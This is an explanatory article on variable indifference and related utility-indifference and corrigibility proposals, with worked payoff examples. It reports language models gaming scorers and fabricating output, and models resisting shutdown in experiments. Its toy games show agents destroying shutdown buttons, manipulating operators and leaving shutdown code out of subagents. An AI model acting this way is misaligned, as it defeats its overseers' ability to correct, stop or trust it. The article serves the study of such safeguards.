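# Variable indifference in AI safety

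## What the 2016 paper proposed

Variable indifference is a proposed property of artificial agents. An agent that has it optimizes its objective without trying to influence a chosen variable to do better on that objective. The variable might be the program that computes the agent's reward, or the opinions of the people who use the system. The name comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), a long paper on how machine learning systems could cause accidents. The paper covers the idea in five sentences and includes no formula, algorithm or experiment for it.

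### Agents, rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its environment, acts on it and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The reward function calculates the reward from the state of the environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer of such a reward function hopes that an agent that earns a high total reward will also have completed the intended task.

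Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The running example in the 2016 paper is a robot that cleans offices. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can disable its vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If the designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for the amount used, it can pour bleach down the drain.

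In 2016 the examples from learning agents were mostly glitches in video games. Language models now regularly exploit flaws in how their work is scored. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that each offered an unintended way to score well. Every frontier model they tested used it at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, the model had to summarize a set of articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero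 (2026) found no remedy so far that keeps working as models grow more capable.

Amodei and colleagues also worried that agents might tamper with whatever computes their reward, a problem they call environmental embedding. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as coming from the environment. In a real system, a sensor, a chip or a person has to compute it, and each is part of the world the agent acts on. An agent that plays a board game, for example, could in principle tamper with the sensor that counts the score. They conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation. Where a human supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

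Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, which means getting reward by changing the process that computes it, either the reward program itself or its inputs. It also happens in real systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the task setup. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, has a separate class for agents that rewrite their tests or exploit the logs and channels through which people check their work.

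### The ninth of ten defences

The 2016 paper offers ten defences against reward hacking, all of which its authors call preliminary. Variable indifference is the ninth. The authors write that designers often want an agent to optimize some variables in its environment "without trying to optimize others". For example, an agent should seek high reward but make no effort to change its reward function or to steer how people behave. The authors imagine a way to route "optimization pressure" around parts of the environment. They expect a real solution to be useful throughout safety research and think it connects to side effects and counterfactual reasoning, though they explain neither link. They end with a caveat about choosing the right variable.

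The paragraph cites no earlier work, while seven of the other nine defences do. The paper cites Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference only in a later overview of related efforts. Utility indifference is a method of adjusting an agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not a given event happens.

A hypothetical example shows what the proposal has to achieve. A cleaning robot can either clean the office or rewrite its reward program. The original program rewards clean floors, while the rewritten one gives a large reward for almost anything and slightly more for clean floors.

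| | Original program runs | Rewritten program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans | 6 | 10 |
| Robot rewrites the program | 0 | 9 |

The robot can bring about only two of these four cells. If it cleans, the original program keeps running and gives 6. If it rewrites the program, the new one runs and gives 9. An ordinary maximizer rewrites the program because 9 is more than 6.

Yet nobody rewarded the robot for rewriting as such. Cleaning earns more than rewriting under either program, with 6 against 0 under the original and 10 against 9 under the new one. With the original program in place, switching from cleaning to rewriting lowers the robot's reward by 6. The change of program then raises it by 9, for a net gain of 3. All of the gain comes from the change of program, and the designers would like to remove that effect from the calculation.

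A penalty would not stop the robot from rewriting its program. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 5 for rewriting, so that the lower left cell falls from 0 to −5. The robot never receives the reward in that cell, because after the rewrite its reward comes from the new program, which has no penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a reward unenforceable. Model lookahead, another defence on the 2016 list, is meant to avoid this problem by penalising the agent when it plans the replacement, while the old program still determines its reward.

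Reward pretraining, the item just before variable indifference, sets the reward function before the agent starts to act. Designers train the function on examples of states and their rewards, or infer it from recorded behavior, so the agent's later behavior cannot influence what the function learns. The authors note that nobody can then keep improving the function. They also suggest that pretraining might address environmental embedding, which seems optimistic because a finished function still runs on a computer, and the robot in the table can still overwrite it. Variable indifference, if anyone could build it, would let engineers update the function and would remove the robot's reason to overwrite it.

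### Four things "indifferent" could mean

The 2016 paper uses "indifference" in two ways. In its discussion of side effects, it warns that an objective covering only one aspect of the world "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path, because the vase appears nowhere in its reward. Indifference in this sense is an omission from the formula. If the designers of the cleaning robot likewise left the reward program out of their formula, the robot would still compare 6 with 9.

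Leaving a variable out of the reward does not stop an agent from using it. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent has reasons to influence the variable if it interacts with things the reward does count. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The reward does not count users' opinions, but polarizing posts may change those opinions, and users whose opinions have changed may click more predictably.

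A second candidate is ignorance, which is the basis of a defence on the 2016 list. Adversarial blinding trains a model so that it cannot represent some part of its environment, or is at least penalised for carrying information about it. A robot with no notion of how its reward arises cannot work out that a rewrite would give it a reward of 9. But it might find the rewrite by trial and error, and Everitt and colleagues, in their study of tampering, leave open whether an agent needs any causal understanding to exploit such an opening. Blinding also removes knowledge that the agent needs for its job. The recommender's designers want it to choose posts that suit each user's interests, which is hard if it can't model users. They want it to know its users well without trying to influence them.

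Another option is for the agent to leave the variable alone. This may be the worst of the four, although it sounds the safest. The 2016 paper considers penalizing any change from the initial state of the environment, but rejects the idea because the agent would then resist every other source of change, including the actions of other people. If the agent guards its reward program against all change, its designers cannot repair it. Everitt and colleagues show this in a version of the grid world. The reward program starts out wrongly rewarding the agent for gathering rocks, and a visit to the user's square corrects it. An agent that plans to keep its current reward function avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. Another design evaluates its plans with its current reward function but ignores how a change to that function would alter its later behavior. This agent neither avoids the user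 nor tampers with the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

On the remaining reading, the agent does not use the variable as a means. It may know all about its reward program, and its actions may affect the program, but it never chooses an action because of the reward that effect would bring. Farquhar and colleagues describe such an agent as one that does not intend to affect the variable, which they explicitly distinguish from trying not to influence it and from keeping it constant. Only this reading fits the 2016 paper's wording, that the agent should do its work without "trying" to manipulate people. An office robot changes human behavior merely by working there if staff start leaving their cups on the floor because it will pick them up. No useful robot could avoid all such effects, but designers can ask that it not choose where to clean in order to make people untidy.

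On this reading, the link to side effects is looser than the paragraph suggests, because a robot with no use for a broken vase will still break a vase that stands on its shortest route.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

Later formal work on the idea uses causal diagrams, which consist of variables and arrows. An arrow means that one variable can directly affect another, and the arrows never form a loop. The cleaning robot's diagram has three variables: its action A, the reward program B that is running when the reward comes due, and the reward C. Arrows lead from A to B because the robot can rewrite the program, from B to C because the program computes the reward, and directly from A to C because a clean floor scores better than a dirty one. The action affects the reward by two routes, and the one through B is the problem. A variable that carries an effect of the action to the objective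 is called a channel. The recommender has the same diagram, with posts, opinions and clicks in place of A, B and C.

An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the agent as indifferent to anything downstream of its action that is not on a path to value. A path does not guarantee an incentive, because each arrow represents a possible influence that may be zero.

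In the office, B does lie on such a route, and the designers may be unable to change that, but they can change the calculation the robot uses to choose. They can do this with an intervention, written do(B = b), which sets B to the value b from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the diagram, the arrows into B disappear. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that nothing else in the system changes.

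Setting a variable differs from observing it. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* describes the difference as active alteration against passive observation. If an engineer finds the rewritten program running, the robot must have spent its time rewriting, because in this example only the robot could have put the program there. Its reward is then 9. If the engineer instead installs the rewritten program while the robot cleans, the reward is 10, from a cell of the table that the robot could never reach alone. Reasoning about that cell means asking what would happen if the world were different in one respect, which is presumably the link to counterfactual reasoning that Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

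The robot compares 6 with 0 under do(B = original) and 10 with 9 under do(B = rewritten). It cleans in both cases, so the choice of b makes no difference here. If the two columns had favored different actions, someone would have had to choose which program the robot should plan with, and the 2016 paragraph has no rule for that.

### The wrong variable

The paragraph ends with a caveat that the designers have to make sure the variable they single out is the one they care about in the world, and not an "aliased or partially observed" version of it. A variable is aliased, roughly, when two different things appear to be the same.

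Suppose the company keeps a logged copy of the reward program, which its engineers can read and check, while the robot's computer runs another copy. The engineers build an agent that is indifferent to "the reward program", and in their model that phrase refers to the logged copy. The construction works as designed. The robot gains nothing by changing the logged copy and leaves it intact, so anyone who checks the log finds the original program. But the robot still compares 6 with 9 as before, edits the copy that runs, and gets 9.

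Partial observation causes a similar failure. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward program from tampering with its inputs. A robot that closes its eyes changes the inputs but not the program, so indifference to the code would not restrain it. Farquhar and colleagues note that when the agent observes only part of the protected state, their method must also block the routes through the unobserved part, which assumes that the designers know that part exists. In her post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's, Jessica Taylor also warns that the variable will be hard to define precisely in practice.

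Human behavior is probably even harder to specify than code. A program has an exact text, and engineers can in principle find every copy of it. Designers who want to protect the opinions of a recommender's users may have only questionnaire answers to go on, and a system that is indifferent to those answers can still benefit from changing opinions the questionnaire didn't cover.

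## Armstrong's utility indifference and how it differs

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a way to stop an agent from caring about one particular event. In its scenario, a person holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against people. An AI that wants to keep running would have reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's goals in a single respect, so that it would not care whether the explosives went off and would have no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

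### The correction

A utility function u assigns a number to every possible world, meaning a whole course of events, and the agent acts to maximize the expected value of u. In Armstrong's setup, the explosives go off only if a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, comes out 1. X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the designers can set p very close to 1.

Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, the set E0 holds the worlds where X = 0 and E1 holds those where X = 1. U(E0) is the utility the agent would expect if it were certain to end up somewhere in E0, and likewise for U(E1). The agent then gets a new utility function v:

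- If X = 0, v = u.
- If X = 1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose U(E0) is 10 and U(E1) is 2. The correction is −2 + 10 = 8, so every world in E1 gains 8. If E1 holds two equally likely worlds worth 1 and 3, they are now worth 9 and 11. Their average is 10, and the agent still prefers the better of the two. The general proof takes two lines, with V for the expected value of v:

V(E0) = U(E0), because v and u agree when X = 0.
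V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

The agent expects 10 whether p is 0.5 or 0.999, so it gains nothing by worrying about p.

Each history needs its own correction. If the history above and another with U(E0) = 4 and U(E1) = 0 are equally likely, the averages are 7 and 1, which gives a common correction of 6. With that correction, an agent that learns it is in the first history compares 10 with 8 and prefers X = 0. In the second, it compares 4 with 6 and prefers X = 1. Separate corrections of 8 and 4 keep it indifferent in both.

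Much of the method's appeal is that no one has to understand u. But someone still has to sort the worlds. Armstrong thinks humans are unlikely to manage this and calls leaving it to the AI potentially dangerous.

### Compensation for a chance event

Armstrong's method compensates the agent for an event, whereas the requirement in the 2016 paragraph is that the agent's effects through a variable should not count. The two can lead to the same choice, but they differ in what the agent cares about beforehand. Before X, the corrected agent values every plan at U(E0), the utility the plan would bring if X came out 0, so it has no reason to prepare for X = 1. An agent with variable indifference could care a great deal about doing well under each value of the variable, as long as it did not count any gain from changing that value.

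The methods also apply to different kinds of variable. Armstrong's proof that the correction holds for sets of histories assumes that X is independent of everything before it. He prefers to use a quantum measurement because p then stays constant. The variables in the 2016 paragraph are reward functions and human behavior, which an agent can control.

Armstrong's 2010 formula gives an undefined value when applied to the cleaning robot. Let X = 1 mean that the rewritten program is running. If the robot rewrites the program, X = 1 is certain, so the worlds in which it rewrites the program but the original still runs have probability zero. U(E0) is the probability-weighted utility of those worlds divided by their probability, so it becomes 0/0. Armstrong warns of this case. The designers could take the missing value from the table, where it is 0, and the correction would then lower the value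 of rewriting from 9 to 0, below the 6 for cleaning. But that 0 describes what would happen under an intervention, which the 2010 formula cannot compute.

### Events the agent can influence

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) extend the approach to such events. They call an event unriggable if its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. Their example of a riggable event is set at a concert venue that may serve alcohol only to adults. A robot at the door gives wristbands to people it takes for adults. Half of the attendees are adults, and when the robot judges by looks, it is wrong one time in three. It can ask for ID, but it loses 1 point each time it does. A human then checks the ID of 1% of attendees, corrects any wrong decision and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. The same robot later works at the bar, where it earns 1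 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

If the robot judges honestly by looks, half the attendees get a wristband and a drink, and fines subtract an average of 1/300, so it scores 149/300 per attendee. If it gives everyone a wristband, it serves all but the 1 in 200 whom the human catches and scores 99/100, so it chooses to do that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy makes the bar reward depend on whether the attendee would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of checking every ID, instead of on whether the attendee actually has one. This condition holds for all adults and no one else, whatever the robot does at the door. The default policy is a poor one because it loses a point per attendee, but the robot never has to follow it, since the policy is used only to define the reward.

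| Average score per attendee | Bar reward depends on the actual wristband | Bar reward depends on the default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot judges by looks | 149/300 | 1/6 |
| Robot gives everyone a wristband | 99/100 | 0 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a serious limit of the remedy. People cannot use the event to control the agent, because what they actually do no longer determines the reward. If the event were a shutdown command, the agent would respond to the command people would have given under the default policy, even if it had since done something alarming that the default policy never would.

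Another of their methods still uses the real event. At the bar, the robot gains or loses points only for attendees whose ID the human has checked, based on the age the check revealed. The robot can't influence who gets checked or how old they are, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Once the wristbands are on, though, it goes by the wristband each attendee actually has. The method requires a random human check like this one, which the venue already has but designers elsewhere would have to find or build.

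Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a one-off reward given when an agent's goal changes, which comes closest to the 2010 correction. The agent receives what it would have expected under the old goal, minus what it now expects under the new one, so it gains nothing by preparing for the new goal early. However, it has no reason to preserve the rule that grants this reward, because it loses nothing by deleting it. To give the agent a reason, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal.

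### The shutdown button and the lottery

A shutdown button is a harder test because its designers want the agent to respond when someone actually presses it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down after someone presses the button. They show that the agent will try to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and will try to cause it if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing harm so that its programmers press the button.

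They therefore added a correction to the shutdown branch. It equals the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if someone does. The resulting agent shuts down after a press. Until then, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press the button, and that belief causes the next problem.

Suppose ordinary work is worth 50. A lottery ticket pays 1,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10, and a sensible agent goes to work. But this agent can also buy the ticket and build a device that presses the button if the ticket loses. The button now stays untouched only if the ticket wins, so the expected normal utility given "not pressed" is 1,000. The correction pays the same amount in the other branch. If shutting down is worth 0, the plan is worth

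1/100 × 1,000 + 99/100 × (0 + 1,000) = 1,000.

The agent abandons its work for the lottery and gets itself shut down in 99 cases out of 100. Benja Fallenstein described this in a 2014 post on "infinite improbability drives". Soares and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, while building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10. They add that an agent without access to the button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever its luck is bad, so that people shut it down.

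The mistake is to treat an observation as an intervention. Observing that nobody pressed the button is evidence that the ticket won. Setting the button to "not pressed" from outside leaves the odds at 1/100, so the plan is worth 10 and the agent goes to work. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but leave the details to later work.

Armstrong's own version avoids this flaw as long as the agent cannot influence X, but it has a milder one. According to the *forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), Fallenstein argues that Armstrong's approach can still be read as shifting the agent's probabilities, and that the agent still does stupid things as a result. Suppose the agent in the earlier example with 10 and 2 is offered a bet that adds 1 to its utility if X = 0 and subtracts 1,000 if X = 1. U(E0) rises to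 11 and U(E1) falls to −998. The correction grows from 8 to 1,009, so the agent expects 11 either way and accepts the bet, although with p close to 1 it will almost certainly lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke count this "effective disbelief" among the uses of indifference, for designers who want an agent to act as if some event could never happen.

The X = 0 worlds are also an odd standard of comparison. In them, people have tried to change or stop the AI and failed because of a freak accident. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* says these people will be panicking and trying again. Designers would rather have the AI be indifferent between people choosing one goal for it and people choosing another, but the same post warns that this comparison reintroduces improbability drives.

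### Machines that do not stop

The 2015 paper describes another failure, which involves subagents, the programs and machines that an agent builds to help it. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy construction machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly longer to write, so normal utility is 99 with it and 100 without it. If someone presses the button, the shutdown utility is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000,000 if they keep going.

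The corrected agent leaves the shutdown code out. Its expected utility always equals normal utility given "not pressed", so it compares 99 for including the code with 100 for leaving it out. The million doesn't affect the choice because the correction cancels it exactly. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent leaves the code out however small the inconvenience and however large the damage. They say Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. They consider the subagent problem harder to fix than the lottery because compensation is central to the technique.

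The difference between compensating for an event and ignoring an influence matters most here. An agent could evaluate its plan once with the button set to "pressed" and once with it set to "not pressed", and add the results. Writing the shutdown code would score 99 + 0 and leaving it out would score 100 − 1,000,000, so the agent would write it. It would still gain nothing from making a press more or less likely, because both settings are fixed in the calculation.

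### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when utility indifference does keep people in control. They call a person vigilant if that person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, given what the person knows. Their result needs four conditions:

- Whenever the agent plans its early actions as if no shutdown request will come, the person remains vigilant.
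- Those early actions leave the agent able to obey a request later, including by shutting down its subagents.
- Under every policy, a request and the absence of one both have some chance of occurring.
- Under every policy, shutting down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

If the penalty for disobedience is large enough, the agent obeys every request that actually arises, and on average the person benefits or loses nothing.

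The theorem is correct, but its first two conditions assume away manipulation and runaway subagents, which are most of what designers worry about. The third prevents the correction from becoming 0/0. Carey and Everitt prove a similar result for what they call causal indifference, the alternative that sets the request by intervention. Their result still requires the person to remain vigilant, but it drops the third condition and requires only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent now has a reason to keep obedience possible.

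They also construct a case in which both methods fail. An operator is equally likely to want the AI shut down or left running. Manipulating the operator happens to raise the AI's normal reward, but it may also stop the operator from asking for a shutdown they want. The AI therefore manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request comes. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas it would have been 0 if the AI had shut down. The AI is indifferent to the request, but it harms the operator's judgement as a side effect, much as the robot carrying a box breaks a vase.

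### Agents that respect human preferences

An agent with decent goals might not need utility indifference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes an argument of this kind against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In that theorem, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. This indifference differs from Armstrong's because it concerns the agent's own tampering.

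Thorstad replies that the assumption fails once someone has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences will rank a history in which it complies above one in which it evades the request. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something it has found but prefers to drop it when told to. The request is also evidence of danger, because people who urgently ask for a shutdown have probably seen some.

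The argument shows that Thornley's theorem alone cannot establish that such agents will resist, but it is weaker as a substitute for indifference. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 2, and evading a request reduces its payoff by c, the agent complies only if c is more than 8. If staying on were worth 1,000, c would have to be more than 998. Designers install a shutdown button partly because they may have got such weights wrong. Thorstad answers that the dispute concerns catastrophes, where the agent would have to be almost unconcerned with people to carry on after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects such unconcern should argue for it. This demand is reasonable, but it leaves the designers relying on the agent's goals.

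Timing is a further difficulty. However large c is, an agent that has received a request can get no more than 2, while an agent that nobody has asked gets 10. It therefore gains 8 by preventing the request. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, and an aversion to disobeying requests doesn't ensure this. The agent would also have to be averse to manipulating people before they ask.

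Caring about people's preferences also doesn't help much if the agent misjudges them. Thorstad cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a standard solution that relies on updating beliefs. In this approach, an agent infers a person's preferences from their behavior and acts on them. In Carey and Everitt's example, such an agent has an operator with one of three preferences. The agent can manipulate the operator in a way that it expects to distort their reports, and then correct for the distortion. If it is wrong about how this operator responds, the operator's expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had left the operator alone and obeyed.

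Thorstad discusses experiments with mixed results, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next step would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%.

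## An objective that ignores effects through one channel

Armstrong's correction compensates an agent so that it stops caring about an event. In her post on ignoring effects through a channel, Jessica Taylor instead changes how the agent scores its actions, so that the score excludes anything the agent gains by changing one chosen variable. Her first example is an agent that maximizes its reward signal but ignores the source code of the program that determines the reward, and so has no incentive to rewrite that code.

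Taylor's post was online by 7 April 2016, when a reader commented on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared that June. Its second author is Olah, whose idea Taylor was formalizing, and its paragraph on variable indifference uses the same example as the post. The paragraph cites nothing, so a link to the post is an inference, but Olah's connection to both and the shared example make it a fairly safe one.

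### How the formula works

The formula has three variables. A is the agent's action, B is the variable to protect, and C is the outcome, to which a function U assigns a utility. There are also two distributions over actions, d and d′, each of which gives every available action a probability. The calculation starts by drawing an action from d and finding the value of B that results. It then draws a second action from d′, sets B by intervention to the value already found, and works out C. The average utility over all such draws is

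v_d(d′) = Σ d(a) · P(B = b | do(A = a)) · d′(a′) · E[U(C) | do(A = a′), do(B = b)],

where the sum runs over every a, b and a′. A distribution d is a solution if no d′ scores higher than d itself.

The agent therefore treats B as fixed at the value that results from its actual behavior, and checks whether a different action would have done better with B unchanged. It can do this even if it knows that its actions affect B. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues put the same aim, counting only effects that bypass the protected variable, into a more general framework.

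Sometimes only a random choice is a solution. One commenter on Taylor's post gives a simple case. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it as B, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent always outputs 0, B is always 0, and with B fixed at 0, outputting 1 would score better. Always outputting 1 fails for the same reason. If the agent picks each number half the time, B is also 0 half the time. With those odds for B held fixed, both outputs score ½ on average, so the agent can't improve its score by changing its choice. Its real utility is 0 in every case, because the opponent always copies it.

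Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem to show that a solution always exists. Each d has a set of best replies, which are the distributions that score best against the values of B that d produces. A solution is a d that belongs to its own set. The theorem guarantees one because the sets are never empty, any mixture of two best replies to the same d is also a best reply to it, and the sets have a kind of continuity. That is, if a sequence of distributions approaches a limit and their best replies do too, the limiting reply is best for the limiting distribution. Game theorists use the same theorem to show that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A program that finds such equilibria can also find these solutions. The number of solutions matters, but the theorem doesn't determine it.

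### The cleaning robot again

Suppose the cleaning robot rewrites its reward program with probability r and cleans otherwise. Nothing else affects the program, so the rewritten version runs with probability r. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the two actions score

cleaning: 6(1 − r) + 10r = 6 + 4r
rewriting: 0(1 − r) + 9r = 9r.

Cleaning scores higher by 6 − 5r, which is at least 1 whatever r is. A robot that rewrote its program even occasionally could raise its score by cleaning more often, so the only solution is to clean every time. With this formula, the designers get the answer they wanted without penalizing tampering or banning the robot from touching its program.

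This result depends on the rewritten program giving slightly more reward for cleaning than for rewriting. If it gave 10 for both, rewriting would score 10r and cleaning would score 6 − 6r more. That lead disappears at r = 1, when the robot is certain to rewrite its program and so judges both actions by the rewritten one. Always rewriting would then be a second self-consistent solution, because a robot that expected to rewrite would have no reason to clean instead. If the rewritten program gave 11 for rewriting and 10 for cleaning, the robot would strictly prefer rewriting once it expected to do it.

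The case is plausible because an agent that tampers with its reward would presumably install a program that gives the maximum reward whatever happens, which makes the two payoffs equal. If the designers told the robot to take the highest-scoring solution, the original problem would return, because rewriting scores 10 and cleaning scores 6.

### Two shutdown games

Taylor works through a game in which the protected variable is a shutdown button and the agent has four actions. If the button is not pressed, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button is pressed, its utility is 10 if it simply shut down, 5 if it pressed the button itself and then shut down, and 0 otherwise.

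| Action | Utility under "not pressed" | Utility under "pressed" | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Not pressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Pressed |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Not pressed |

An ordinary maximizer compares the actual outcomes. Destroying the button is worth 9, pressing it is worth 5, and shutting down or making ten paperclips is worth 0, so the maximizer destroys the button. Under Taylor's objective, shutting down scores 10q and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − q), where q is the probability of a press. Pressing the button always scores half as much as shutting down, and destroying it scores nine tenths as much as making ten paperclips, so the agent does neither.

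If the agent always made paperclips, the button would certainly be pressed, and shutting down would score better. If it always shut down, the button would never be pressed, and making paperclips would score better. The only solution is to do each half the time, which scores 5 under the objective.

The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its score of 5 comes entirely from combinations of button state and action that never occur. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and it gets 0 because it has made no paperclips. It also gets 0 when it makes paperclips, because someone presses the button.

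The game gives the agent no chance to react after the button is pressed, so Taylor also describes a ten-step game. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button or shut down permanently. A person presses the button after the eighth paperclip unless the agent has destroyed it, and the agent can see when it is pressed. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and otherwise the number of steps it spends switched off.

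Taylor proposed a solution in which the agent makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shuts down, which scores 5. A commenter pointed out that the agent could do better by making eight paperclips and then looking at the button. If it saw a press, it would shut down for the last two steps, and if not, it would make two more paperclips. With a 50% chance of a press, this scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6, so Taylor's proposal was not a solution.

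A further comment works out the right one. Let p be the chance of a press. Only two plans can be best:

- Shut down at once, which scores 10p.
- Keep making paperclips unless a press comes, which scores 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p.

These are equal at p = 5/9. The agent follows the paperclip plan with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9, and the objective scores this at 50/9, or about 5.6. The actual average is 10/9, because the paperclip plan earns 2 and shutting down at once earns nothing.

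This improves somewhat on the four-action game, since an agent that is making paperclips now stops when it sees the button pressed. But in four runs out of nine, the agent switches itself off at the start, even though nobody has asked it to or will ask later. An ordinary maximizer would score 9, either by destroying the button first or by pressing it and staying off for the remaining nine steps.

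The objective does better with the earlier example of construction machines. The agent includes the shutdown code whenever the probability of a press is above about one in a million.

### Evidence about the button

Another commenter found a game in which the objective does harm even though the agent has no influence over the button. The agent sees a fair coin tossed, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, the button is pressed if the coin landed heads. A paperclip has value only if the button is pressed, and a staple only if it isn't. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 when it has value, and a staple 2.

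The sensible plan is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which yields 2.5 on average. But the objective draws B independently of the coin the agent has seen, so it always gives a press a probability of ½. Under this objective, a paperclip scores 1.5 and a staple scores 1, whichever way the coin landed. Following the coin scores only 1.25, so the agent always makes paperclips and gets an actual average of 1.5.

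One reply defended this behavior by arguing that the agent should ignore the coin, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the designers asked the agent to ignore effects through the button. That seems to misread the request. The designers want the agent to ignore the effects that its own action has through the button, and here its action has none. An ordinary maximizer would follow the coin and pose no danger to the button.

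In the commenter's example, people may reach for the button several turns before they press it, perhaps because lightning has struck the agent or because it has started making too many paperclips. The designers would like the agent to treat these signs as evidence that its goal is wrong and shut down safely before it does more damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. An agent with Taylor's objective does not react to the signs.

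### Armstrong's fixed distribution

Armstrong suggested a simpler objective in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. An ordinary maximizer uses the probability of B given its action and its evidence, P(B = b | A = a, e). Armstrong replaces this with P(B = b | e), which treats B as independent of the action. Calculating that probability still requires an assumption about how the agent would behave, so the method needs a second distribution over actions, which stays fixed while the agent optimizes the first. In Taylor's objective, the two distributions have to match.

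Fixing the second distribution removes the self-confirming solution in the robot example. If the designers assume any nonzero chance that the robot cleans, then cleaning scores strictly higher than rewriting when the rewritten program gives a reward of 10 for everything, so the robot cleans. The agent can also use evidence under this method. In the coin game, an agent that has seen heads assigns probability 1 to a press and makes a paperclip.

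Armstrong suspected that the method might behave oddly because there is no natural choice for the fixed distribution. According to the first reply to the note, this could happen because the assumed actions need not resemble what the agent really does. If the agent is assumed to act at random, and people don't press the button when it acts at random, the agent will be confident that no press is coming and will not look at the button.

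Suppose the fixed distribution in the four-action game has the agent shut down nine times in ten and make paperclips the tenth time, so that q = 0.1. Making ten paperclips then scores 9, more than any other action, so the agent always does it. But someone then presses the button every time, and the agent earns 0. Taylor's objective prevents this mistake by requiring the assumed behavior to match the real behavior. A commenter suggested using a well-calibrated prediction of the agent as the fixed distribution, perhaps from a stronger AI that only answers questions. This would come close to meeting Taylor's requirement.

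In a second proposal from the same discussion, the agent recalculates at every step. It accounts for everything it has already done and seen, and treats only its current choice as having no effect on B. After doing something that might provoke a press, the agent will look at the button, even though it may not have expected to beforehand.

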